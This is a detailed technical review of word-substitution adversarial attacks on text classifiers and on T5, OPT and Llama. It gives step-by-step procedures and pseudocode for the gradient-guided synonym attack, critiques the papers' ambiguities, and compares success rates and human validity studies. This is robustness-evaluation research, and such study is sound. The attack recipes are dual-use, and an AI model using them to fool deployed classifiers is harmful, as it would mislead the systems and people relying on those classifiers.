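In a text classifier, the boundary point almost never corresponds to an actual text, so Meng and Wattenhofer use it only as a direction to aim for. They attacked two kinds of network, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. In each of them, an encoder turns the text into a single vector v, and one fully connected layer turns v into class scores. The attack proceeds in rounds:

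1. The attacker replaces each word in turn with a blank, an unknown word whose embedding is all zeros, and records how far the probability of the correct label drops. The word with the largest drop is the target.
2. WordNet supplies synonyms for the target word.
3. DeepFool, applied to v and the last layer only, finds the nearest boundary point b. The direction to aim for is r = b − v.
4. The attacker inserts each synonym, runs the encoder to get a new text vector v′, and computes how far the text has moved towards the boundary: (v′ − v) · r / ‖r‖.
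5. The synonym with the largest value goes into the text. If even the largest value is negative, the text stays as it was.

The attack stops when the answer changes, when it has tried every word, or when it reaches a limit of 50 replacements on IMDB or 25 on AG News.

In the festival review described earlier, the distance to the boundary fell from 1.56 to 0.01 when "smashing" replaced "great", and "unquestionably" took it to −0.79, on the other side. We can check DeepFool's formula with these figures. With two classes, the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and dividing it by the distance gives the gradient's length. The original 96.37% for "positive" gives a margin of 3.28, and 3.28 / 1.56 = 2.10. The final 15.88% gives −1.67, and −1.67 / −0.79 = 2.11. The two lengths match apart from rounding, as they should when the last layer is linear and the boundary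 is flat. For another review, where "wordy" replaces "tedious", Meng and Wattenhofer report a final distance of −1.89 with a probability of 40.21%. This is probably a misprint, because the same calculation gives a distance of −0.19 for that probability.

This attack largely avoids the long-jump problem of HotFlip because it runs the encoder on every altered text, so it measures the effect of a replacement on the text vector instead of estimating it. It approximates only the last layer, which takes so little time to run that the attacker could compute the exact probability of the correct label with almost no extra computation. The projection therefore serves to rank synonyms differently rather than to save computation. The attack as a whole takes a lot of computation. Blanking the words of an average 258-word review takes up to 258 forward passes, and the attack repeats this after every replacement,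 so eight replacements take about 2,000 passes.

Meng and Wattenhofer compared their attack with PWWS, a greedy synonym attack that ranks replacements by the drop in the correct label's probability.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Words changed | PWWS success rate | PWWS words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 88.5% | 96.1% | 3.2% | 89.0% | 3.6% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 85.7% | 99.1% | 3.0% | 84.1% | 3.8% |
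| AG News | CNN | 92.2% | 86.5% | 16.3% | 86.0% | 10.0% |
| AG News | LSTM | 91.2% | 87.1% | 14.9% | 79.9% | 15.3% |

The geometric attack did clearly better than PWWS in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the CNN on AG News, the success rates are too close to tell apart because the researchers ran PWWS on only 1,000 random examples. PWWS also changed far fewer words in that case. The replacement rates are much higher on AG News than on IMDB because news items are shorter than reviews. They amount to about seven words per news item and eight per review.

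The researchers then took 100 altered texts and their originals from each dataset and showed each text to five crowd workers. On IMDB, the workers' majority label was correct for 92% of the original reviews and 90% of the altered ones. On AG News, it was correct for 90% of the original news items and 81% of the altered ones, counting texts without a majority label as errors. Workers also rated similarity to the original from 1 to 5. Altered reviews scored 3.40 and altered news items 3.29, but identical copies of the reviews scored only 4.13, compared with 4.96 for the news items. The workers had trouble comparing long texts, which makes the IMDB changes look larger than they were. Workers also rated how likely it was that a machine had modified the text. Their average rating was 2.59 for the original reviews and 3.14 for the altered ones, and 2.18 for the original news items and 3.16 for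 the altered ones.

### Moving the attack to BERT

Meng and Wattenhofer designed their attack for networks in which a word has the same embedding in every context. Meng and colleagues adapted it to BERT by changing three steps, mainly because they needed an attack fast enough to generate new examples during training.

To choose which word to replace, the attack runs one backward pass instead of blanking out words, and targets the word whose gradient has the largest norm. If the tokenizer has split a word, the attack averages the gradients of its pieces. It then takes candidate replacements from BERT's predictions for that position and discards those whose cosine similarity to the original word is below 0.5. It measures similarity with counter-fitted vectors, which are word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

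Third, the attack no longer looks for the nearest boundary point. It projects each change in the text vector onto the gradient of the loss instead. How much this matters depends on the number of classes. If s is the score and p the probability of each class, and y is the correct one, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = Σ p(k) · (∇s(k) − ∇s(y)), summed over all wrong classes k

With two classes, the sum has a single term, so the gradient points in the same direction as DeepFool's step. With more classes, the gradient combines the directions towards all the wrong answers, weighted by their probabilities, while DeepFool's step points only towards the closest wrong answer.

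The new version took 0.44 seconds per AG News item and 2.02 per IMDB review, while TextFooler took 2.48 and 8.69. Against BERT classifiers with ordinary training, it succeeded on 86.2% of AG News items, 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 79.6% of DBpedia entries, within two percentage points of TextFooler on all three. It also changed fewer words than TextFooler, for example 18.6% compared with 25.7% on AG News.

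### The attack on T5, step by step

Yang and colleagues based their attack on this version and applied it to T5, OPT and Llama, which answer in text. The procedure below follows their order and uses the rule from Meng and colleagues, with a note, wherever they leave out a detail.

Yang and colleagues fine-tune each model on the target dataset, starting from the public pretrained weights. To save memory, they store most weights as 8-bit numbers and use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer.

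**Joining instruction and text.** The model receives one sequence of tokens containing an instruction P, such as a question about the sentiment of the review, and the text S to classify.

**Computing the loss.** The correct answer is a word or phrase y, for example "negative". If it consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, P, S)

At each position, the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens and assigns a probability to the next correct one. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logs of these probabilities. For a two-token label with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The attacker can compute this without having the model generate an answer.

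In T5, the backward pass carries the gradient from the scores of the label's tokens through the decoder. The gradient then enters the encoder through cross-attention, the connections that pass the encoder's vectors to the decoder, and ends at the embeddings of the input tokens. In OPT and Llama, the label follows the input in a single network, so the backward pass stays within that network.

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, each piece has its own gradient, and the attack averages them. This can make an important word look unimportant, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, if a word's two pieces have gradients of (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.4, 0.2), with lengths of 0.63 and 0.45, their average is (0.1, 0.2), with a length of only 0.22.

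**Picking a target word.** Yang and colleagues use the gradients to find influential words but do not say how they choose one as the target. The natural choice is the word with the longest gradient, as in the BERT version.

The attack lists candidate replacements and discards those whose cosine similarity to the target word is below a threshold ε.

**Choosing the replacement.** Let g be the gradient, e the current embedding and e(c) the embedding after inserting candidate c. The attack picks the candidate with the highest value of

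|(e(c) − e) · g| / ‖g‖

Dividing by ‖g‖ turns the dot product into the length of a projection, but doesn't change the ranking, because ‖g‖ is the same for every candidate in the round.

**Repeating.** The attack puts the chosen word into the text and starts again from the loss, for N rounds.

In pseudocode, with e read as the word's embedding:

```
for each test text S that the model classifies correctly as y:
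    repeat at most N times:
        L = loss of the label y, given instruction P and text S
        for each word w in S:
            g(w) = gradient of L at w, averaged over its tokens
        t = unchanged word with the longest gradient          (assumed)
        C = candidates for t with cosine similarity >= epsilon
        for each c in C:
            score(c) = |(e(c) - e(t)) . g(t)| / length of g(t)
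        replace t in S with the c that has the highest score
        if the model's answer to the new text is not y:
            record a success and stop                         (assumed)
```

The restriction to unchanged words also comes from Meng and colleagues. Without it, the attack could replace the same word round after round, because a replacement doesn't necessarily shorten the word's gradient.

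### A label among thousands of words

In a two-class model with a classification head, the attacker can tell from the loss alone whether the attack has worked. The answer flips when the probability of the correct label falls below one half, that is, when the loss rises above 0.69. A model that writes its answer spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, so the loss can rise well above 0.69 without changing the answer. Suppose the probability of "positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and that of "negative" rises from 0.05 to 0.1, while the rest is spread over many unrelated words. The loss has risen by 0.81 to 0.92, but "positive" is still the most probable answer.

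The sum in the gradient formula now runs over all other tokens in the vocabulary, so part of the gradient may point towards words that aren't labels. After fine-tuning, most of the remaining probability probably lies on the other labels, in which case the gradient is close to that of a classifier with a head. A model without fine-tuning might respond differently. Yang and colleagues count any output other than the label as an error, as Raffel and colleagues do.

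An attacker could aim at a specific wrong label by using a margin between label words, such as

m = log p("positive") − log p("negative")

Dividing m by the length of its gradient would give DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary between those two answers. Yang and colleagues refer to DeepFool, although their formulas contain only the loss of the correct label and no margin like m. They suggest that DeepFool finds its direction more easily in a model with a head.

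The model processes the text and the instruction together, so changing the instruction can change a review's gradients and the words the attack targets. A measured success rate therefore applies to a model with a particular instruction wording. An attacker could also use gradients to change words in the instruction, but this would test whether the model understands a reworded task rather than whether it can classify a reworded text. Yang and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings of S, which excludes the instruction P. Two of their three published examples show the instruction, and it is unchanged in both.

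### What the description leaves open

The three versions of the attack differ more than their common name suggests.

| Step | Meng and Wattenhofer | Meng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target word | Largest drop in probability when blanked | Longest gradient | By gradient, rule not given |
| Source of candidates | WordNet | BERT's predictions | DeepFool, method not explained |
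| Minimum cosine similarity | None | 0.5 | ε, value not given |
| Direction for the projection | From the text vector to the nearest boundary point | Gradient of the loss at the text vector | Gradient of the loss at the embeddings |
| Sign of the projection | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Limit on replacements | 50 on IMDB, 25 on AG News | 20 | N, value not given |

The formula takes the absolute value of the projection, which could seriously weaken the attack. A negative projection means that the replacement should lower the loss and make the model more certain of the right answer, but the formula ranks a large negative projection above a small positive one. In the earlier worked example, the gradient was (0.8, −0.6), the current word's embedding was (0.2, 0.1), and the best candidate had an estimated rise in loss of 0.30. Another candidate with the embedding (0.9, 1.6) would pass a similarity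 threshold of 0.8, because its cosine similarity to the current word is 0.83. Its estimated change in loss is 0.56 − 0.90 = −0.34, and the rule would pick it because 0.34 is more than 0.30.

Yang and colleagues expect the loss to increase from round to round, so their program may well use the signed value. Their description of the BERT version also uses the absolute value, yet that attack succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews. If the program did follow the printed formula, some rounds would have weakened the attack, and the models would look more robust than they are.

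A second problem is the symbol for the embedding, written eᵢ in the original. In the first step it stands for the embeddings of the input sentence, and the attack takes the gradient with respect to them. In the third step, the attacker computes "new text vectors" after each replacement and assigns them the same symbol. This allows at least two different attacks:

- If eᵢ is a word's embedding, the score is HotFlip's first-order estimate with its sign removed, and the attack is as fast as HotFlip but makes the same errors on long jumps.
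- If eᵢ is a vector for the whole text, as in the two older versions, the attacker has to run the network on every candidate. This measures what a replacement does to the text vector, but it costs many more passes. T5's encoder also produces a vector for each token instead of one for the text, so the attacker would first have to combine them in some way.

The two descriptions agree if the "text vector" is the list of all input embeddings joined end to end. Replacing a word then changes only that word's part of the list, and the projection onto the gradient reduces to the word's own score. This is perhaps the most likely reading, but it fails when the new word has a different number of tokens from the old one, because the two lists then differ in length and the attacker cannot subtract one from the other.

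The role of DeepFool is also unclear. Yang and colleagues describe it as identifying potential replacement words, but DeepFool returns a point in a continuous space. Turning that point into a list of words requires another rule, such as taking the words with the closest embeddings, and they don't give one.

The appendix by Yang and colleagues describes the hardware, the 8-bit weights and the size of each dataset. It does not give N, the threshold ε, the number of candidates per word or the number of texts they attacked. The first version of their paper, from May 2024, omits these details too.

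In the published IMDB results, the attack changed an average of 14.1% of the words for T5-3b, or about 39 words in an average review. If each round replaces one new word, N was probably at least 40 there, twice the limit in the BERT version. The replacement rates on IMDB also range from 3% to 14% across models. They would be nearly equal if the number of replacements were fixed, so the attack presumably stops once the answer changes.

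The number of attacked texts determines how far to trust a small difference between two models. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, but researchers often attack only a sample. Meng and colleagues, for example, used 1,000. A success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 attacked texts and about 9 with 100.

### One published example

Yang and colleagues print one altered text for T5. They label the model "T5-780M", presumably meaning the 770-million-parameter T5, since the 780M size appears nowhere in their results. They say the text is from IMDB, although it is a 39-word complaint about a restaurant. They don't print the model's answers before and after the attack, but the correct label must be "negative".

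The input begins with a short question about the review's sentiment, followed by the review. The attacker computes the loss for the answer "negative" and the gradient at each word of the review. Yang and colleagues don't give the order of the replacements, so suppose "messed" has the longest gradient in the first round. If the tokenizer splits it into two pieces, the attacker averages their gradients. Among the candidates that pass the cosine filter, "eventhough" has the largest projection, so it replaces "messed".

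The candidates that included "eventhough" more likely came from a table of word vectors that contains common misspellings than from WordNet, which would hardly list a misspelt conjunction as a synonym for a verb. The word is also a poor match, which suggests that ε was low or that the table places unrelated words close together. Because "eventhough" probably splits into several tokens, the attacker would also need a rule for comparing words with different numbers of tokens.

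The attack then recomputes the gradient and moves on. By the end, it has changed eight words:

| Original | Replacement |
|---|---|
| lunch | brunch |
| pickles | marinated |
| messed | eventhough |
| think | imagining |
| waitress | miss |
| joked | jokingly |
| places | place |
| eat | devoured |

That took at least eight rounds and changed 20.5% of the words, compared with an average of 11.4% for T5-770m on IMDB. Only the second of the review's two uses of "waitress" changed, because the attack scores each position separately. The attack left "expensive", "good" and "better" unchanged, though a human reader would probably notice them first when judging the sentiment. Either their gradients were shorter than those of words like "lunch", or no candidate for them passed the filter.

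## Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

A model's changed answer is an error only if the original answer is still correct for the altered text. In the restaurant review, the attack spoils the grammar and some of the meaning, producing phrases like "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders". A reader would still call the review negative, so the original label is still correct.

Yang and colleagues print two other altered texts. For Llama-7b, the attack changed three of the 36 words in a news item about camera phones: "Music" became "Melody", "makers" became "manufacturers" and "introduced" became "unveiled". The item still means the same thing, though its headline is slightly odd. For OPT-2.7b, the attack changed 16 of the 48 words in an MRPC pair about road repairs. "Culvert" (a pipe that carries water under a road) became "drains" in the first sentence, where crews now "mount a nouvelle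 drains", and "septic" in the second.

The road-repair pair is unusual because the attack changed a third of its words. The average for OPT-2.7b on MRPC is 5.3%, or about three words per pair. But Yang and colleagues report no human ratings of their altered texts, so the share of valid examples in their results is unknown. The best available evidence comes from studies of similar attacks.

### Why MRPC is especially exposed

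In a film review, a replacement can change the meaning a lot without changing the correct label, as long as the sentiment stays the same. The same is true of news topics, where a story about a culvert would probably be in the same category as one about a septic tank. In MRPC, the label records whether two sentences mean the same thing, so changing the meaning of one sentence can be enough to change the correct label.

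Before the attack, both sentences described crews installing a culvert so that motorists could travel. Afterwards, one is about drains and chauffeurs on an avenue, and the other is about a septic and motorists on a highway. Yang and colleagues don't print the correct label. If it was "yes", a careful reader could now reasonably answer "no". The attack would count as a success if the model switched to "no", even though the model would be right.

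This problem mainly affects pairs whose correct label is "yes". If two sentences already differ in meaning, replacing words in each rarely makes them equivalent, so "no" usually remains correct. Separate success rates for the two labels would help show how much the problem inflates the MRPC results, but Yang and colleagues report only one rate per model.

A similarity filter does not solve this, because it compares each replacement only with the original word, not with the other replacement. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, a replacement's vector can be up to 37 degrees from the original's. Two replacements on opposite sides of the original can then be 74 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of only 0.28. With a minimum of 0.5, as in the BERT version of the attack, the similarity between the two replacements can fall to −0.5. An attacker could reduce the problem by making the same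 replacement in both sentences wherever they share a word.

### A criterion from machine translation

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes judging attacks on translation models, which are encoder-decoder models like T5, by whether they preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation.

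To measure this, they compare the original source sentence with the altered one, which gives a similarity s between 0 and 1. They also compare the model's translations with a human reference translation. If the similarity to the reference is t before the attack and t′ after it, the relative loss is

d = (t − t′) / t, or 0 if the translation did not get worse

An attack succeeds if s + d > 1, meaning it damages the translation more than the source. For example, if s = 0.87 and d = 0.24, source similarity has fallen by 13% and translation quality by 24%, so the sum is 1.11 and the attack succeeds.

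In classification, d is 1 whenever a correct answer becomes wrong, so the sum exceeds 1 if the two texts have any similarity. Michel and colleagues note that the threshold would have to change for classification. The usual solution is to set a separate minimum for the source similarity, such as the ε of 0.84 in Li and colleagues' definition.

Their attacks use HotFlip's first-order estimate to replace one word at a time. The loss is the sum of log(1 − p) over the words of the reference translation, where p is the probability of the correct next word, so it rises as the model becomes more likely to make a mistake. They tested three sets of permitted replacements:

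- **Unconstrained:** any word in the vocabulary. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the attack replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building").
- **Nearest neighbour:** one of the ten words with the closest embeddings. These are more likely to be related in meaning, and the shorter jump makes the first-order estimate more accurate. Here the attack chose "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is still a poor match.
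- **Character swap:** a misspelling made by swapping letters inside the word, such as "Puorquoi". The result must not be in the model's vocabulary.

Michel and colleagues then asked French speakers to rate 900 pairs of original and altered sentences, 300 for each attack, with equal numbers of one-, two- and three-word changes. The scale ran from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning and well-formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement.

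The human ratings were used to choose an automatic measure. ChrF, which compares short sequences of characters, correlated best with them (0.59), but it is still a rough substitute for a human judge. The correlation was 0.44 for METEOR, which accounts for synonyms, and 0.42 for BLEU, which requires exact word matches.

The main experiment replaced three words in each sentence. These are the chrF results for an LSTM that translates whole words from French to English. The scale is 0 to 100, so an attack has to score above 100 to succeed on average.

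| Attack | Source similarity | Relative loss in translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| Character swap | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

The unconstrained attack hurt the translation most, but it damaged the source just as much. Restricting replacements to close neighbours reduced the damage to the translation by 40%. Only character swaps consistently scored above 100 across languages and models.

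The comparison is somewhat biased against synonyms, because chrF scores a typo high when most characters stay the same but scores a perfect synonym low when it is spelled differently. The nearest-neighbour attack preserved the source better than character swaps did in Czech and German, though not in French, as measured by METEOR.

Training on invalid examples also harms a model. Michel and colleagues trained the French-English model only on altered sentences, paired with the original translations. With unconstrained replacements, its chrF score on ordinary text fell from 55.7 to 53.4, probably because many translations no longer matched the altered sentences. With character swaps, the score was 55.6.

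### What human judges say about synonym attacks

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning and grammar. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced a black-box attack based on a genetic algorithm and reported that human judges still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, retested TextFooler and the genetic attack with a stricter question. They argue that people may call two texts "similar" because only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. So they asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed 4 as the minimum. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more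 errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. On single sentences from film reviews, judges could tell whether a text was real or altered by TextFooler 69% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

These findings are consistent with the earlier ones, since a text can lose part of its meaning and keep its label. But some altered texts lose their original label too. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and the new label is arguably correct.

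Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, went further and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They ran four attacks on BERT and showed crowd workers 100 replacements from each, with a few words of context. Workers rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether each change preserved the meaning, and a replacement counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). Two of the four researchers, Meng and Wattenhofer, had designed the original geometric attack and later worked on the T5 study with Yang.

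An attack usually makes several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every one of them is. If a share p of replacements is valid and a share q(i) of attacks makes i replacements, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

Σ q(i) · pⁱ

With TextFooler, a single replacement was valid 24% of the time (p = 0.24). At that rate, two replacements are both valid 5.8% of the time, and three are all valid 1.4% of the time.

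| Attack | Source of candidates | Replacements rated above 5 | Attacks estimated valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 3% | about 1% |

The last column probably underestimates how many attacks are valid. The formula assumes that valid replacements are spread evenly over texts, but they may well cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms. In the extreme case where 24% of texts had only valid replacements and the rest had none, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is instead too optimistic, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each is acceptable alone. Their workers never judged a complete altered text, so we cannot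 tell from the ratings whether the estimate is too low or too high.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, had people judge complete texts. A text counted as valid if it kept its original label and the meaning of the part that determines the label. On average, 20.0% of the texts from a synonym attack were valid, and 25.5% from an attack that takes its candidates from a language model. Both figures are well above the estimates by Hauser and colleagues, but about three quarters or more of the "successes" were still not clear errors by the model.

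Much of the change in meaning comes from the candidate words. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores the senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend" for the right sense and "urge" for a different one. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in AG News items and found that only 20% matched the sense in the text, while 75% were synonyms of another sense.

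Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the vectors TextFooler uses include, on average, 0.22 synonyms with the right sense and 1.01 with a wrong one. BERT's top 30 predictions for a masked word included only 0.08 with the right sense. Both counts rely on WordNet and on software that guesses which sense a word has, so they miss replacements that fit the context but aren't listed as synonyms. The counts are still evidence that the candidate sets are poor, though they don't measure precisely how poor.

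*Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found, using automatic measures and human judgements, that most attacks fooled their classifiers but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the label.

### How far success falls under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set new limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and the minimum similarity between the original and altered sentences to 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The search procedure and the BERT classifiers stayed the same.

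| Dataset | Task | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | Sentiment of single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average meaning rating rose from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR. The minimum similarity between words accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing that requirement raised the success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%. Removing the sentence limit instead raised it to 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 15.0%.

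Hauser and colleagues used a much milder limit, a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the original word and its replacement. This still cut the success rate of PWWS on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4%, and of BERT-Attack from 79.4% to 20.7%. Yet TextFooler already has this limit, and workers accepted only 24% of its replacements. The minimum similarity that Yang and colleagues used is unknown, so their absolute success rates are hard to interpret.

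However, the low success rates under strict rules may understate a model's vulnerability. Hauser and colleagues found that replacements with higher similarity scores are more likely to be valid, but workers also accepted some that scored below the limits Morris and colleagues had set. A strict filter discards those along with the bad ones. The true rate of valid attacks on these BERT classifiers is therefore probably between the rates in the table's two columns, and likely closer to the lower one.

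### Can a shared rule still rank models?

Researchers who use these attacks can reasonably reply that people often write clumsy text, and that a classifier that reads a clumsy complaint as praise is fragile whether or not the wording is natural. Chen and colleagues defend noticeable changes for this reason. Their example is a review with the typos "chancs" and "takke", which a similarity filter might reject although a user could easily have written it. This defence applies to the restaurant review, since its label is still clear, but not to the road-repair pair if the correct answer there has changed.

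A comparison between models doesn't require every altered sentence to keep its meaning. If the same attack with the same rules succeeds on 80% of texts for one model and 40% for another, the second model is probably more robust, even if many of the successful attacks on both changed the meaning.

Shared rules are certainly necessary. Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than the genetic attack had achieved, but when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, the genetic search won, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. But shared rules are enough only if the share of valid examples is about the same for each model. The rate of valid successes is

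valid success rate = measured success rate × share of successes that are valid

The share of altered sentences that keep their meaning depends on how many words the attack changes. Chen and colleagues had three people judge 50 successful examples at each level of alteration.

| Words changed | Valid, synonym attack | Valid, language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 46% |
| 10% | 32% | 44% |
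| 30% | 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% |

If the first few replacements fail against a larger model, the attack changes more words, so the examples that eventually succeed are more often invalid. Yang and colleagues' results for SST-2 show how this could affect a ranking. The attack succeeded on 73.0% of sentences for T5-60m and 76.7% for T5-11b, so the largest model looks slightly weaker than the smallest. But the attack changed 14.3% of the words for T5-60m and 20.4% for T5-11b. Interpolating between the 10% and 30% rows for the synonym attack suggests that about 29% and 26% of the successful examples are valid. The valid success rates would then be 21.5% and 19.7%, which reverses the ranking.

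The valid shares in this calculation come from a different attack, and with 50 examples each, they have margins of error of more than 10 percentage points. The calculation shows that the ranking is unreliable, not that T5-11b is more robust. The ranking reverses if T5-11b's valid share is more than 5% below T5-60m's in relative terms, and the formula by Hauser and colleagues would imply a much larger gap. In an average 20-word sentence, the two rates amount to about 2.9 and 4.1 replacements, and with p = 0.24 the extra 1.2 replacements would cut the valid share by more than 80%.

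The reply is more convincing for other datasets. On AG News, the attack changed 17% to 19% of the words for every size of T5, so invalid examples should inflate all the success rates by a similar factor. On DBpedia, larger T5 models had lower success rates and mostly needed more replacements, so correcting for invalid examples would increase their advantage. For MRPC, the shares measured by Chen and colleagues are a poor guide because the correct label is much easier to change.

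A fairer comparison would hold the number of replacements constant. Chen and colleagues score a model at each level of alteration and combine the scores, giving half the weight to the lowest level. By this measure, the larger of two versions of RoBERTa, a classifier closely related to BERT, was more robust on SST-2 against every kind of change they tested, including synonyms.

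## How does attack success change as models grow?

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models on each of the five datasets and attacked them all with their gradient-based method. The models were T5 at five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, OPT at six sizes from 125 million to 13 billion, and Llama at 7 and 13 billion.

### T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters

Each cell gives T5's clean accuracy, followed by the attack success rate (ASR). An asterisk marks an ASR that conflicts with other numbers in the same paper.

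| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-60m | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.80 / 0.96 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.60 |
| T5-220m | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.58 |
| T5-770m | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.29 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
| T5-3b | 0.91 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.21 | 0.99 / 0.13 |
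| T5-11b | 0.91 / 0.66* | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.15* | 0.99 / 0.11 |

On AG News and DBpedia, where the model classifies texts by topic, the ASR fell with every increase in size. Clean accuracy hardly reflects this drop, because it stayed flat on both datasets from 770 million parameters upwards while the ASR roughly halved. On DBpedia, T5-770m and T5-11b both had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but the attack overturned 25% of the smaller model's correct answers and only 11% of the larger model's.

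The pattern on SST-2 was quite different. The ASR rose from 0.73 for the smallest model, T5-60m, to 0.94 at 770 million parameters, then fell to 0.77 for the largest, T5-11b. Before the attack, T5-11b classified 96.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 90.8% for T5-60m. It lost that advantage under attack, when its accuracy fell to 22.5% and that of T5-60m fell to 24.2%.

On MRPC, the ASR fell from 0.96 to 0.78 at 770 million parameters and then rose again to 0.92 at 11 billion.

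Some of these turning points may come from individual training runs rather than model size. On SST-2, T5-770m had the highest ASR of any T5 and the lowest clean accuracy, 87.4%, lower than that of a model a thirteenth of its size. T5-220m had the same combination on IMDB, with a clean accuracy of 80.1%. On MRPC, T5-770m had the lowest ASR and the highest clean accuracy. A larger T5 would normally be at least as accurate as a smaller one, so a few of the fine-tuning runs probably went badly and left models that were less accurate and easier to attack.

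Bad runs don't explain why T5-11b, the largest model, did so poorly on SST-2 and MRPC. It was the most accurate T5 on SST-2, and its clean accuracy on MRPC was 88.8%, close to T5-770m's 89.2%.

On SST-2, the attack succeeded about as often against larger models, but it had to change a steadily larger share of the words, so in that sense they were harder to fool. On MRPC, the attack changed 12.0% of the words for T5-770m but only 8.7% for T5-11b, so the larger model was weaker by both success rate and share of words changed. Part of the 0.92 success rate on MRPC may come from sentence pairs that really no longer had the same meaning after the substitutions.

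### OPT and Llama

OPT was much harder to attack from the start. At 125 million parameters, its ASR was between 0.16 and 0.28 depending on the dataset, which left less room for improvement. The 13-billion-parameter model had a lower ASR than the smallest on four of the five datasets:

- On IMDB, the ASR fell at every step, from 0.230 to 0.150.
- On MRPC, it rose from 0.218 to 0.247 at 350 million parameters and then fell to 0.116.
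- On AG News, it rose until 1.3 billion parameters, from 0.259 to 0.283, and then fell to 0.181.
- On DBpedia, it peaked at 0.294 at 350 million parameters and ended at 0.202.

SST-2 is the exception. Its attack success rate fell from 0.159 to 0.104 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.185 at 13 billion, the highest of all six sizes. Clean accuracy hardly changed (96.9% and 96.6%).

On the topic datasets, attack success rate (ASR) fell less with model size for OPT than for T5. Between the smallest and largest models, OPT's ASR fell by 0.04 to 0.05 per tenfold increase in parameters on the four datasets where it decreased. T5's ASR fell by 0.19 on AG News and 0.21 on DBpedia for the same increase.

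The two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, had similar ASRs. The larger model's ASR was lower on IMDB (0.130 against 0.135) and AG News (0.177 against 0.216), but higher on SST-2, MRPC and DBpedia, with the largest increase on DBpedia (0.266 against 0.233). Yang and colleagues take this to mean that size did not matter much for Llama, but the two models are too close in size to tell. If Llama's ASR fell with size at the same rate as OPT's, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters would lower it by only about 0.01.

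Meng and Wattenhofer proposed that, for their small classifiers, tasks with more possible answers are harder to attack. T5's results on AG News and DBpedia are consistent with this, but OPT's and Llama's results contradict it. Both 13-billion-parameter models had a higher ASR on DBpedia, which has 14 categories, than on any of the two-class datasets.

### Is the difference due to architecture?

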